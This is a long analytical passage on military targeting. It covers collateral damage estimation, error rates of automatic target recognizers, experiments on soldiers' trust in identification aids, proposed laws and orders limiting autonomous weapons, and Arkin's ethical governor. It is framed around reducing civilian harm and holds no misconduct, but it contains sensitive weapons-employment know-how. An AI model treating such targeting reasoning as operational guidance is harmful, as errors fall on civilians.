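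Gersten later helped to run the air war against Islamic State. He sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a higher figure, and says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". That could mean senior approval was a formality, or that Gersten called only about strikes he was sure of. A cut-off can also work without anyone refusing a request, if planners choose a smaller bomb or a different hour to stay below it. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, told the newspaper there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to less harm. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a cut-off of zero backfired by giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

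The Pentagon dropped the cut-off in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. The edition of the instruction that removed it is classified, so outsiders can't see what now requires higher-level approval. Citing more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration has lowered the level of authorization for lethal force and widened the categories of targets. A government can loosen a graded authorization this way without changing the tables or the weapons.

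### What the estimate keeps and leaves out

Besides a yes or no, the final result gives the commander the level the analysis reached, the warhead and fuse to use and, at level 5, the expected casualties by time of day. The analyst must also brief the commander on the assumptions and point out the added risk if the images of the area are more than 90 days old.

The final estimate mostly omits the probabilities. Suppose 20 people are standing in the open just outside the radius, each with a 9 percent chance of a serious wound. On average, 1.8 of them would be seriously wounded, but the estimate is "low" and nobody counts them. The real chance is usually smaller because of the rounding and the allowance for misses. The casualty estimate also has no confidence interval, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting it as a precise count.

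The accuracy of the estimates is also unclear. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, told Defense Daily that his team used old census figures. He also said that the Pentagon has not compared predicted deaths with actual ones since ground investigations stopped in 2015. The Pentagon answered that it generally isn't practical to measure how well one tool reduces casualties. Larry Lewis, a researcher on civilian casualties, strongly disagreed, because predicted and actual harm differ.

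The method leaves out weapon malfunctions, passers-by, and explosions that the strike sets off. In March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike didn't know civilians were inside. The snipers had been correctly identified, so better target identification would not have prevented the deaths.

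### Assuming the target is the right one

The method's first question is whether someone has positively identified the target. This is someone else's job, and the analyst only confirms that it has been done. If it hasn't, the analysis stops. Otherwise, the analyst treats the identification as certain. A footnote to this question in the 2015 instruction reads, "Operational feedback indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification."

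On open ground at long range, 32 percent of the objects the howitzer recognizer declares to be howitzers are civilian vehicles. If nothing civilian is near the target, the collateral damage estimate is "low" at level 1, with no casualty estimate. But if each civilian vehicle has a crew of four and a hit kills them all, the strikes will kill an average of about 1.3 civilians each. McNeal's *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* cites US officials as saying that the president or defence secretary had to approve any pre-planned strike by the NATO-led force in Afghanistan if planners expected even one civilian casualty. Under that rule, a planner who included identification errors in the estimate would have needed such approval for these strikes.

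According to McNeal, fewer than 1 percent of the pre-planned operations that followed the method caused collateral damage. Where such damage did occur, the causes were:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Failure to identify the target correctly | 70% |
| Weapon malfunction | 22% |
| A deliberate decision that the military advantage outweighed the harm | 8% |

The method assumes a correct target and a working weapon, so only the last row shows the kind of harm it estimates. The method can still be useful. That row's share may be low because analysts changed or stopped the strikes that would have killed the most bystanders, leaving mainly the errors they weren't asked to look for.

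The non-profit research group CNA (2018) found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. Troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a helicopter crew fired on a convoy carrying women and children because the crew expected an attack. CNA's figure is lower than McNeal's, probably in part because CNA counts casualties, including those from ground fighting, while McNeal seems to count incidents.

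Neither figure is a misidentification rate, which would also require a count of the civilians whom troops looked at and correctly left alone. Both figures may also be too low. A force that kills a farmer it took for a fighter is likely to record a dead fighter, and the mistake may never be discovered unless someone visits the site. Bystanders killed next to a real target are easier to recognize as civilians.

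The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), published by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), attributes 153 deaths in 2025 to three air strikes in Yemen. It doesn't give the cause of any of them, although identifying causes is one of the stated purposes of the department's assessments. The units involved did not interview witnesses or visit the sites. For one strike, the report's table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, while its text lists 47 killed and 68 injured.

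The records may get worse. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff and scrapped a records database. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, write that the reaction may lead to a partial restoration of the programme.

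### A similar scale for recognizer errors

A scale for recognizers would need a table of misidentification rates in place of the table of radii, and the rates would be harder to keep current. A warhead's effects are roughly the same in every war, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that radii based on rolling terrain and soft soil can be much too small on flat, open ground. Recognizers can lose most of their accuracy in new scenes, as the Chinese radar tests showed, so testers would probably have to run new trials for each theatre and after each major software update. The technical group now reissues its radii every year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) required it to do so at least twice a year.

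The scale would also need a table of base rates, giving the number of civilian vehicles per target. The collateral damage method uses similar tables for population density, which regional commands fill in for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. A base-rate table could use the same columns, with market days among the special events.

Officials would have to decide how cautious to make the tables. If they used the upper end of each confidence interval, much as the technical group rounds up its radii, even the howitzer recognizer's best cell would fall below the 80 percent threshold. Every declaration would then be "high" and need another check.

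The checks matter more than the rank of the person who approves the strike. Levels 2 to 4 of the collateral damage method make the attack less dangerous, and senior approval is needed only when they have failed. For a recognizer, the equivalent is better evidence. In the howitzer example, flying closer to a vehicle in the village raises the probability that a declaration is correct from 30 to 59 percent. Suppose a second sensor then confirms 80 percent of the howitzers but only 5 percent of the civilian vehicles the recognizer mistook for howitzers. That leaves 68 of the original 85 correct declarations and 3 of the 60 wrong ones, which raises the probability to 96 percent. A general looking at the same picture as the crew can weigh the military value differently or order them to wait, but she can't tell a crane from a howitzer much better than they can.

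Someone would have to choose the right row of the table and notice when no row fits. Collateral damage analysts take a course, pass two exams and then make estimates under supervision before they may work alone. They must requalify after a year without practice. Analysts of recognizer errors would need similar training, plus some knowledge of what the software was trained on.

### When there are only seconds

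The collateral damage method has a shorter version for fleeting targets, in which a forward observer or the aircrew makes the estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" with more risk, normally rule out level 4, and advise having at least one certified analyst in the approval chain. The method doesn't limit self-defence, and it isn't required for tank cannon or most aircraft guns, because their danger to bystanders comes mainly from where the rounds land, not from the explosion. A recognizer that points out targets to a tank gunner would therefore be used in engagements where the method isn't required.

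On a recognizer scale, the tables would work best in a fast engagement, because software can look up an error rate almost instantly if it can determine which conditions apply. Analysts and senior commanders can't contribute in a few seconds, so they would have to do their work beforehand. According to CNA, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan did something similar from 2009, studying normal civilian life in an area before an operation so that troops had fewer judgments to make under fire. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions.

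A senior commander could also approve some conditions in advance and require a second look in others. But a second look takes time too, and when there is no time, a "high" result can only mean holding fire. If the object is an incoming missile, it may then kill the people the weapon was supposed to protect.

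## Experiments on telling soldiers how reliable an identification aid is

A scale for recognizer errors would be worthwhile only if people make better decisions with error rates than with a plain label. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Canada's military research agency tested this with an identification aid for infantry, and Bryant (2009) summarizes the project in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

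The aid uses a unit on the soldier's rifle to send a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply means "friend". If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder isn't working. A soldier therefore needs to know how often an "unknown" is an enemy.

### One number, told or withheld

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published the main experiment in *Human Factors* in 2009. Their 24 participants decided whether to shoot soldiers who appeared in a simulated battle. They did this without an aid, with an aid whose "unknown" meant an enemy 67 percent of the time, and with one whose "unknown" meant an enemy 80 percent of the time. The experimenters told half of the participants these percentages and left the others to work them out.

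Both figures are easy to reproduce with an example of 100 enemies and 100 friends. If a quarter of the friends' transponders fail, 125 people show up as "unknown" and 80 percent of them are enemies. If half fail, 150 people show up as "unknown" and 67 percent are enemies.

Participants who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more appropriately. The others had trouble estimating its reliability, even after using it repeatedly. Those who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief in the aid's reliability was only weakly related to reliance on it.

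Signal detection theory gives "appropriately" an exact meaning here. A soldier who gets an "unknown" can still look for herself, and the best cut-off for what she sees follows the same rule as for the howitzers. It is the number of friends per enemy among the "unknowns", multiplied by the harm of shooting a friend relative to the harm of sparing an enemy. If both mistakes are equally bad, she should shoot when what she sees is more than half as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend with the 67 percent aid, and more than a quarter as likely with the 80 percent aid. The experimenters calculated each participant's actual cut-off from the shares of enemies and friends that he shot, and compared it with the best one. A participant relied on "unknown" too much if his cut-off was lower than the best one, and too little if it was higher.

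Bryant reports the effect on reliance but gives no count of friends shot, so an invented soldier has to show what a wrong cut-off does. Without an aid, she judges 77 percent of friends and 77 percent of enemies correctly. With the aid, out of every 100 "unknowns":

| Enemies among the "unknowns" | Figure the soldier believes | Friends shot | Enemies spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 67% | 13 | 8 |
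| 67 | 80% | 19 | 3 |
| 80 | 80% | 11 | 4 |
| 80 | 67% | 8 | 9 |

Believing the wrong reliability figure adds only one or two mistakes per 100, but it changes which mistakes the soldier makes. With the less reliable aid, six more friendly soldiers die if she overestimates its reliability.

The table also shows that appropriate reliance does not guarantee safety. A soldier who uses the 80 percent aid perfectly shoots 11 of the 20 friends who didn't reply, because a dead friend and an escaped enemy are counted as equally bad. If a dead friend counts four times as much, the best cut-off for the 67 percent aid leads her to shoot 4 friends and spare 26 enemies. In an experiment, the researchers set these weights, but in a war a soldier can't learn from the error rate alone how her commander weighs the two outcomes.

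### Where the number appears

A soldier can forget a reliability figure given in a briefing, and the figure can change. In a 2011 article in the same journal, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson therefore tested displays that showed the aid's reliability along with its answer. One display used a patch that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion, like a slice of a pie. They also compared combining identity and reliability in a single symbol with showing them separately.

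People relied on the aid more appropriately with the single symbol. With the dimming patch, they got better at telling friends from enemies, which is a different improvement from choosing a better cut-off. In a repeat of the test with brief views of still scenes, the patch helped only at the lower levels of reliability.

All the displays contained the same information, so how people receive an error rate matters as well as whether they receive it. If a single symbol works better than two separate ones, an annex that stays at headquarters is unlikely to help much. The wording may matter too. Gardony et al. cite research in which people, especially those less comfortable with numbers, understood "1 out of 10" better than a percentage.

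### "Extensive testing and training"

Most soldiers will be told about a recognizer's reliability in words rather than numbers, if at all. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the effect of such descriptions on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. They then got advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as still in testing.

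The better description made people slightly more likely to change their answer, by about 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an algorithm. It had almost no effect on participants who distrusted AI in general, but a substantial effect on those who trusted AI more than average.

Experience with AI had a less obvious effect. People with the least background in AI had about a 20 percent chance of switching after the algorithm's advice, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. That is plausible, but half of the advice was correct, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. The estimate for those with the most background also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both of the survey's knowledge questions about AI.

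Over-reliance of this kind is called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can persist when other information contradicts the system. Rejecting good automated advice is called algorithm aversion.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared the results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still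 in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction (11.7 and 11.4 percent).

Military training may explain the difference, as the paper suggests, but the civilians took the survey three years earlier, and the cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task from the start. The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of rounds, but this probably overstates their distrust. According to the paper, the figure covers only rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. But it is based on 516 rounds, which is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets got any advice from an algorithm (236 × 5 × 44 percent is 519). The figure therefore seems to include many rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet, so the cadet had nothing to reject.

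Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to the description as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was reasonable, since the cadets had been told that one adviser was better tested. However, the experimenters chose at random whether each piece of advice was correct, so the "extensively tested" algorithm was right no more often than the other. The assurance about testing changed what the cadets did even though it did not reflect better accuracy. A soldier who reads that a recognizer is "permitted" may take the word as a similar assurance, though neither experiment tested that.

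Warnings about the enemy can also change when people shoot. In an experiment that Bryant summarizes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village, sometimes after reading that there was a general threat in the area. The warning made them more likely to report hostile soldiers, but they weren't significantly better at finding the real ones, and they mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies.

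### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest recent experiment with military participants is *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), which tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations".

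This is hard to reconcile with the officers who described approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each. Both could be accurate, because people answering a survey have no superior demanding more targets and no standing instruction to accept the software's output. The experiment shows how personnel judge a recommendation when they are free to do so, and its results are less reassuring if an army doesn't allow them that freedom.

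An explanation gives reasons for one recommendation, such as the intelligence behind it, but unlike an error rate, it doesn't show how often recommendations with such reasons turn out to be wrong. A persuasive explanation can lead people to accept more recommendations, correct or not. Less aversion is therefore an improvement only if the recommendations people used to reject were good.

### From the laboratory to a table of cells

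Wang and colleagues tested students in front of a screen. The students were in no danger and lost at most some points for an error. The Canadian project had planned a test in a field exercise, but according to Bryant, no suitable exercise came up. The one available didn't allow direct measurement of the relevant performance, and the forward air controllers, who make key identification decisions, were helping to run it instead of taking part.

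*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements* reports an American experiment under conditions closer to combat. Military police soldiers fired live rounds while wearing goggles that dimmed their sight to different degrees and using a rifle aid that was either 100 or 60 percent reliable. Both the dimming and the aid's reliability had a significant effect. Because it varied visibility and reliability together, the experiment is a small version of a table of cells, though it had only twelve participants.

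The laboratory studies used far fewer conditions than a recognizer's test report contains. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) used three levels of reliability (90, 75 and 60 percent), and Wang and colleagues used two. Participants never had to work out which level applied, because the experimenters told them or the level stayed the same throughout a block of trials. A crew with a table of 120 cells would first have to judge the range, the clutter and how much of the vehicle is hidden, and could pick the wrong cell.

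Civilians are an even bigger gap, because they carry no transponders and the rifle aid always reports them as "unknown". Suppose a patrol with the 80 percent aid expects 80 enemies and 20 friends among every 100 "unknowns", but enters a street where there are also 100 civilians. Now only 40 percent of the "unknowns" are enemies. If the civilians look no more like enemies than the friends do, the invented soldier who still believes in 80 percent would shoot 68 of the 120 people who aren't enemies. If she knew the new figure, she would shoot 18, and far fewer if she considered killing one of them worse than letting an enemy escape. Even though the transponders work as well as before, a disclosed figure helps only if somebody keeps updating it for the people who are actually there.

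### Overload and misplaced trust

The experiments suggest that soldiers can use a single current reliability figure, at least in a simulation, and that it works best as part of the symbol they are already looking at. Nobody gave the participants a long list of error rates, so the experiments don't refute the argument for simple orders, which is that a soldier under fire can't use such a list. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, giving people less time or hiding more of the aircraft made them about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after the algorithm's advice. That was partly sensible, since they could see less for themselves, but it also suggests that a hurried crew will rely more on the recognizer when the crew has the least time to look anything up.

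People can also ignore the extra information. The Australian Army Research Centre put people into realistic simulations with decisions about lethal force and recorded what they did. It concluded that researchers shouldn't assume that people will always take account of the data a decision aid gives them. Anyone who wants to show soldiers error rates should therefore measure whether the soldiers' decisions change, instead of asking whether they found the figures useful.

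The case against hiding error rates is stronger. Wang and colleagues' participants who weren't told the aid's error rate failed to estimate it, even though it was fixed and they were in a calm laboratory. Soldiers in combat have a harder job, because the rate changes with conditions and they often never learn whom they shot. Long experience with an accurate aid may not help either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A crew whose recognizer has done well for months on open ground could thus rely on it too much when they first enter a village.

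Crews who don't know a system's error rate may trust it too little as well as too much. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly but the crew rejected the result, according to Kahn and colleagues. A general warning such as "don't trust the system too much" might have helped the Patriot crews but done harm on the *Vincennes*. Crews need to know the conditions in which a system is likely to be wrong. None of these experiments compared soldiers who had a plain permission with soldiers whose orders named those conditions.

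## Proposals to write conditions into orders

Philosophers, officers and US senators have proposed orders and laws that would limit an autonomous weapon to stated conditions, mostly place, time and type of target. One test of these proposals, using the howitzer example, is whether the commander who signs the order would learn that the recognizer mistook civilian vehicles for howitzers in 4 of 40 trials at long range in villages, and that so few trials leave the true rate uncertain.

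### Rehearsing the decision beforehand

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an advance control directive, in which commanders authorize an autonomous system's actions before an operation, while they still have time to deliberate. It is a military version of the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want if they later can't decide for themselves. The proposal is meant for systems that act too fast for people to follow, systems that act so slowly that people stop paying attention, and swarms with too many members to watch.

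Commanders would prepare by working with the system in trials, exercises and simulations. Engineers would slow down simulations of fast systems, such as cyber defences, enough for commanders to work through each decision and its probabilities, and would speed up simulations of slow operations, such as long undersea patrols.

Rehearsals would convey high error rates well. A commander who watched 50 simulated encounters with civilian vehicles at long range in a village would see about five mistakes, and would probably remember them better than an entry in a table. On open ground at short range, where the rate is 0.5 percent, she would have a 78 percent chance of seeing no mistakes in 50 encounters, so she couldn't tell a low rate from zero. To show her the uncertainty, engineers would have to run the rehearsal at both ends of the confidence interval. For the village at long range, that means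 one or two mistakes at the low end and about twelve at the high end. The engineers would also need the test report first, because a simulated recognizer makes only the mistakes its programmers give it.

Devitt offers a method but leaves whoever writes each directive to set the operational limits and evaluate the risks. A directive could therefore include every cell of the test report or none. The medical comparison is also imperfect because, unlike a patient, who accepts risks to her own body, a commander accepts them on behalf of people who had no part in writing the directive.

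### A checklist for planners

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that Pentagon policy explains how to develop autonomous weapons but gives little guidance on how to use them. He wants rules on who may plan for and operate them, which commanders may release them, what restrictions apply, and what happens after a mistake.

The restrictions include a checklist for mission planners, who would set flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time the weapon may operate without human contact. They would also narrow the target list for each phase of the operation and record why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon, for instance because the enemy is jamming communications.

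The checklist has no entry for error rates, but some of its entries affect them. The flight path largely determines the range and viewing angle, and the engagement area determines whether the drone will encounter villages. A planner who had the test report could draw a path on which the drone never views a village from far away. Without the report, the planner could still complete every entry, but would draw the path to save fuel or avoid air defences.

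Deveraux also considers allowing only targets that are easy to distinguish, such as air defence systems and tracked vehicles. He thinks this would make the weapons much less useful, and prefers to forbid certain uses explicitly and leave the rest to commanders. Under that approach, a recognizer may be used in conditions nobody has tested unless somebody remembers to forbid them, whereas a list of permitted conditions would exclude them by default.

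Deveraux warns against reserving release authority for the secretary of war or a regional commander, which would "turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon". He suggests that joint task forces or divisions could control the most controversial weapons, which operate deep in enemy territory, and that brigades or even battalions could control the others. Under collateral damage estimation, a decision moves to a higher commander as the estimated harm rises, whereas Deveraux's levels depend on the theatre and the type of weapon. A battalion commander knows more than a general about today's snow and traffic, but test results must pass through more levels of command to reach her, and she has fewer people to read them.

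His framework includes training to help with this, and a database of mishaps modelled on the one for aviation safety. Testers could use the database to update the error rates if units also reported how many objects the recognizer had classified correctly.

### Seven principles and 565 questions

Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, proposed seven principles in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. The fourth comes closest to passing the test. It requires anyone who authorizes such a weapon to have "sufficient information" about its expected performance, the target, the environment and the context, including whether noncombatants are present. These cover the error rate, the operating conditions and part of the base rate. But Work doesn't define "sufficient", and a commander who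 is told only that the recognizer met its 3 percent requirement has also received information about the weapon's expected performance.

The fifth principle lets a weapon finish an attack on its own within authorized limits of space and time. Work's history of LOCAAS, a cancelled weapon, shows why such limits matter. This small flying munition could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared unintended engagements, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

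If there is one civilian heavy vehicle for every two square miles and the munition finds no launcher, it inspects 31 civilian vehicles. With a misidentification rate of 2 percent and independent errors, it has a 47 percent chance of mistaking at least one for a target. Halving the area reduces the chance to 27 percent. Limiting the area therefore also limits errors, but a commander can't set a sensible limit without knowing the misidentification rate. Leaders refused LOCAAS altogether, though perhaps they could have accepted it for small areas with little traffic. A data link that would have let operators intervene would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

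*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) collects 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Buyers could turn the questions into contract requirements, and commanders could use them as a checklist before an operation. The questions fall into 13 categories, including whether tests represented the mission's environment and whether the mission's length and area invalidate earlier risk assessments.

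At a minute per question, the list would take more than nine hours, so commanders would need a selection. The form of the answers matters more than the length of the list, because answering "yes" to whether testers tried the recognizer at long range in villages again omits the 4 errors in 40 trials. Asking for the number of trials and errors would take no more space.

### Two Senate bills of June 2026

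Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (S. 4697), on 8 June. It covers weapons that use AI to engage targets and those that only recommend targets. Each system would need limits on its actions, targets and "geographic, temporal, and contextual scope", which it could not widen without explicit human authorization. If it could not complete an engagement within its limits, it would have to stop until people had evaluated the situation.

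The bill doesn't define "contextual scope", so the term could cover clutter, snow and viewing angle, or something as general as "during major combat". Other clauses are more specific. Systems would have to show operators how good and how complete their input data are. A system would need a new review if a change to its software, targets or intended environment made it materially different. Some defensive weapons would be exempt from advance review unless their engagement zone included densely populated areas, in which case reviewers would have to certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians in "high-clutter environments". This requirement singles out one group of cells but doesn't set a maximum error rate for it.

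Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), introduced on 2 June, is stricter. It would ban autonomous weapons unless Congress approved the particular system, with exceptions for a few uses such as defending ships and bases against missiles. A howitzer drone that chose its own targets would need that approval. If an operator selected each target, the drone could operate without it, but only within defined limits of time, place, environment and operation.

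Under the bill, an AI system that supports lethal targeting could not enter operational use until a senior official ensured that the Pentagon had documented the system's "known limitations, failure modes, and assumptions". The official would have to be at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The village at long range would belong in that document, but snow might be left out because the system made no errors in 30 trials there. The commander in the field would get training on limitations and failure modes, and a procedure for passing uncertain cases to other people for review, but the bill does not require anyone to give her the document.

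Both bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which preferred another text. Arms Control Today reports that the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, largely follows a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would require adequate monitoring data for the people controlling a weapon, records of how the weapon selected targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee.

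### An order with three tiers

An order can reflect the test results without containing a single percentage. Suppose the second sensor from the collateral damage example, which confirms 80 percent of howitzers and 5 percent of the civilian vehicles mistaken for them, is a thermal camera on the drone. The 5 percent comes from 10 errors in 200 trials, so its 95 percent interval is 2.4 to 9.0 percent. (Testers need a separate test for this because the original 840 trials produced only 15 such vehicles.)

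The officer who drafts the order keeps the 80 percent threshold and applies a cautious rule. She permits use in a cell if a declaration would be right at least 80 percent of the time even at the upper end of the interval for misidentification. If it would not, she checks whether it would be after a second identification, again using the upper end of both intervals. If that fails too, she prohibits use. With 20 civilian vehicles per howitzer, the results are:

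| Condition | Upper end of misidentification rate | Declarations right, recognizer alone | Right after second identification | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, short range | 1.8% | 70% | 95% | Second identification |
| Open ground, long range | 4.3% | 50% | 90% | Second identification |
| Village, short range | 8.5% | 33% | 82% | Second identification |
| Village, long range | 23.7% | 15% | 61% | Prohibited |
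| Snow | 10% | 30% | 79% | Prohibited |
| Anything untested | unknown | unknown | unknown | Prohibited |

No cell qualifies for use without a second identification. With only 10 civilian vehicles per howitzer, however, the first figure for open ground at short range rises from 70 to 83 percent, which is enough. If "short range" means up to 2 km and the testers went no further than 4 km, the order could read:

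- PERMITTED: over open ground, within 2 km of the object, with no more than 10 civilian heavy vehicles per howitzer in the sector.
- PERMITTED AFTER A SECOND IDENTIFICATION BY THERMAL CAMERA: over open ground within 4 km, and in villages within 2 km, with no more than 20 civilian heavy vehicles per howitzer.
- PROHIBITED: in villages beyond 2 km, in snow, and in any condition not listed. If unsure which line applies, use the stricter one.
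- This order expires after 72 hours or at the next software update.

The officer who signs the order should also see the table, because it shows why each line is there. After a second identification, a declaration in the village at long range would be right 87 percent of the time if the error rates matched their best estimates, but 61 percent if they were at the upper ends of their ranges. The order prohibits it because the small number of trials makes those ranges wide. If testers ran 1,000 trials of each sensor and found the same error rates, the lower figure would rise to 81 percent and that cell of the table would move up a tier.

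### Could a crew follow it?

Air defence crews already work with three statuses, so three tiers are not too many in themselves. But a status changes only on a commander's order, while the tier changes whenever the drone crosses from a field into a village. Experiments with rifle aids suggest showing the current tier in the symbol the crew is watching. Planners can also simplify the task before launch by choosing a flight path that avoids some of the conditions.

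Some weapons leave no time for the middle tier. In the CNAS paper, Work describes a dispenser that releases 40 small munitions, each of which picks its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising every munition would take 40 operators. An order could permit or prohibit such a weapon by area, but the middle tier would be useless unless a machine made the second identification.

Crews also can't apply a condition they can't observe, such as whether a vehicle is half hidden by trees. Testers can instead include half-hidden vehicles in the cells that crews can recognize. Suppose one in ten civilian vehicles in the open-ground trials is half hidden, and the recognizer misidentifies 4 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest. The average error rate is about 0.5 percent. If half the civilian vehicles in the war are half hidden, the rate rises to about 2 percent, slightly above the upper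 end of the interval. Testers should therefore use a pessimistic mix, and someone has to keep checking whether it is pessimistic enough.

### Leaks, false precision and delay

An enemy who captured the test report would learn where the recognizer fails and could move howitzers there. This is a good reason to give the table only to the officer who signs the order and her staff. Similarly, under Gillibrand's bill, a request to Congress for a particular autonomous weapon would put its operational limits in a classified annex. The crew's order would still reveal something if it leaked, but a middle tier leaves the enemy fewer safe places than a simple ban, because howitzers in a village could still be attacked from short range.

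The table can also look more exact than it is, because its intervals cover only chance variation in the test, and the count of civilian vehicles may be not much better than a guess. With 25 vehicles per howitzer instead of 20, the figure for the village at short range falls from 82 to 78 percent, and the village should move to the prohibited tier. A commander should see how close each cell is to the boundary. Still, an order that says only "permitted" relies on the same uncertain count without showing it.

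Second identifications take time, and howitzers often move soon after firing. The camera also fails to confirm one howitzer in five. Using the earlier scoring, with +1 for a correct engagement and −4 for a wrong one, the tiered order scores about +182 with 20 civilian vehicles per howitzer, compared with +45 for the best order without a second identification. Even if half the howitzers escaped during the second identification and no civilian vehicles did, the tiered order would score +80. At 10 civilian vehicles per howitzer, a second identification on open ground at short range raises the score only from 65 to 67, so a crew under fire loses little by skipping it.

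### Who answers for a mistake

Testers, statisticians, lawyers and planners all contribute to a tiered order, so after a mistake each can blame somebody else. The HALO Act would make one "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, but it defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. For a drone in wide use, that could be a general who knows nothing about the place it attacked. The definition is also hard to reconcile with Deveraux's advice to keep release authority at a low level. S. 4656 is more flexible, requiring only an identified person or chain of people with authority that matches the risk.

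Devitt argues that an explicit agreement made in advance gives investigators something to examine after an incident. Suppose a drone 3 km away kills a crane driver in a village. Under the tiered order, investigators can ask whether the crew ignored the prohibition, the drone misjudged the distance, or somebody entered the wrong limit. If the order had been simply "permitted", everyone would have obeyed it, possibly without knowing about the 4 errors in 40 trials.

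Crews might still treat the top tier as proof that someone else has already made the judgment. No wording can fully prevent that, but the order could state that the legal duty to verify a target applies in every tier.

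## Confidence thresholds and abstention inside the weapon

A crew that follows a three-tier order has to keep track of range, terrain and traffic. Under another proposal, the order stays at "permitted" and the weapon is programmed to hold fire whenever its recognizer's confidence is too low. Engineers call it abstention when a recognizer declares no class for this reason.

### Arkin's ethical governor

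In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues demonstrated an early design, the "ethical governor", on a simulated drone. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out. It stores prohibitions from the law of war, which apply on every mission and can't be changed without two-key permission. The rules of engagement for each mission add further prohibitions, and also obligations, such as attacking enemy convoys. The governor allows an attack only if it breaks no prohibition and fulfils at least one obligation. It also searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if that harm is still too great relative to the target's importance.

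In one demonstration, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a permitted zone. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, a convoy stands near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

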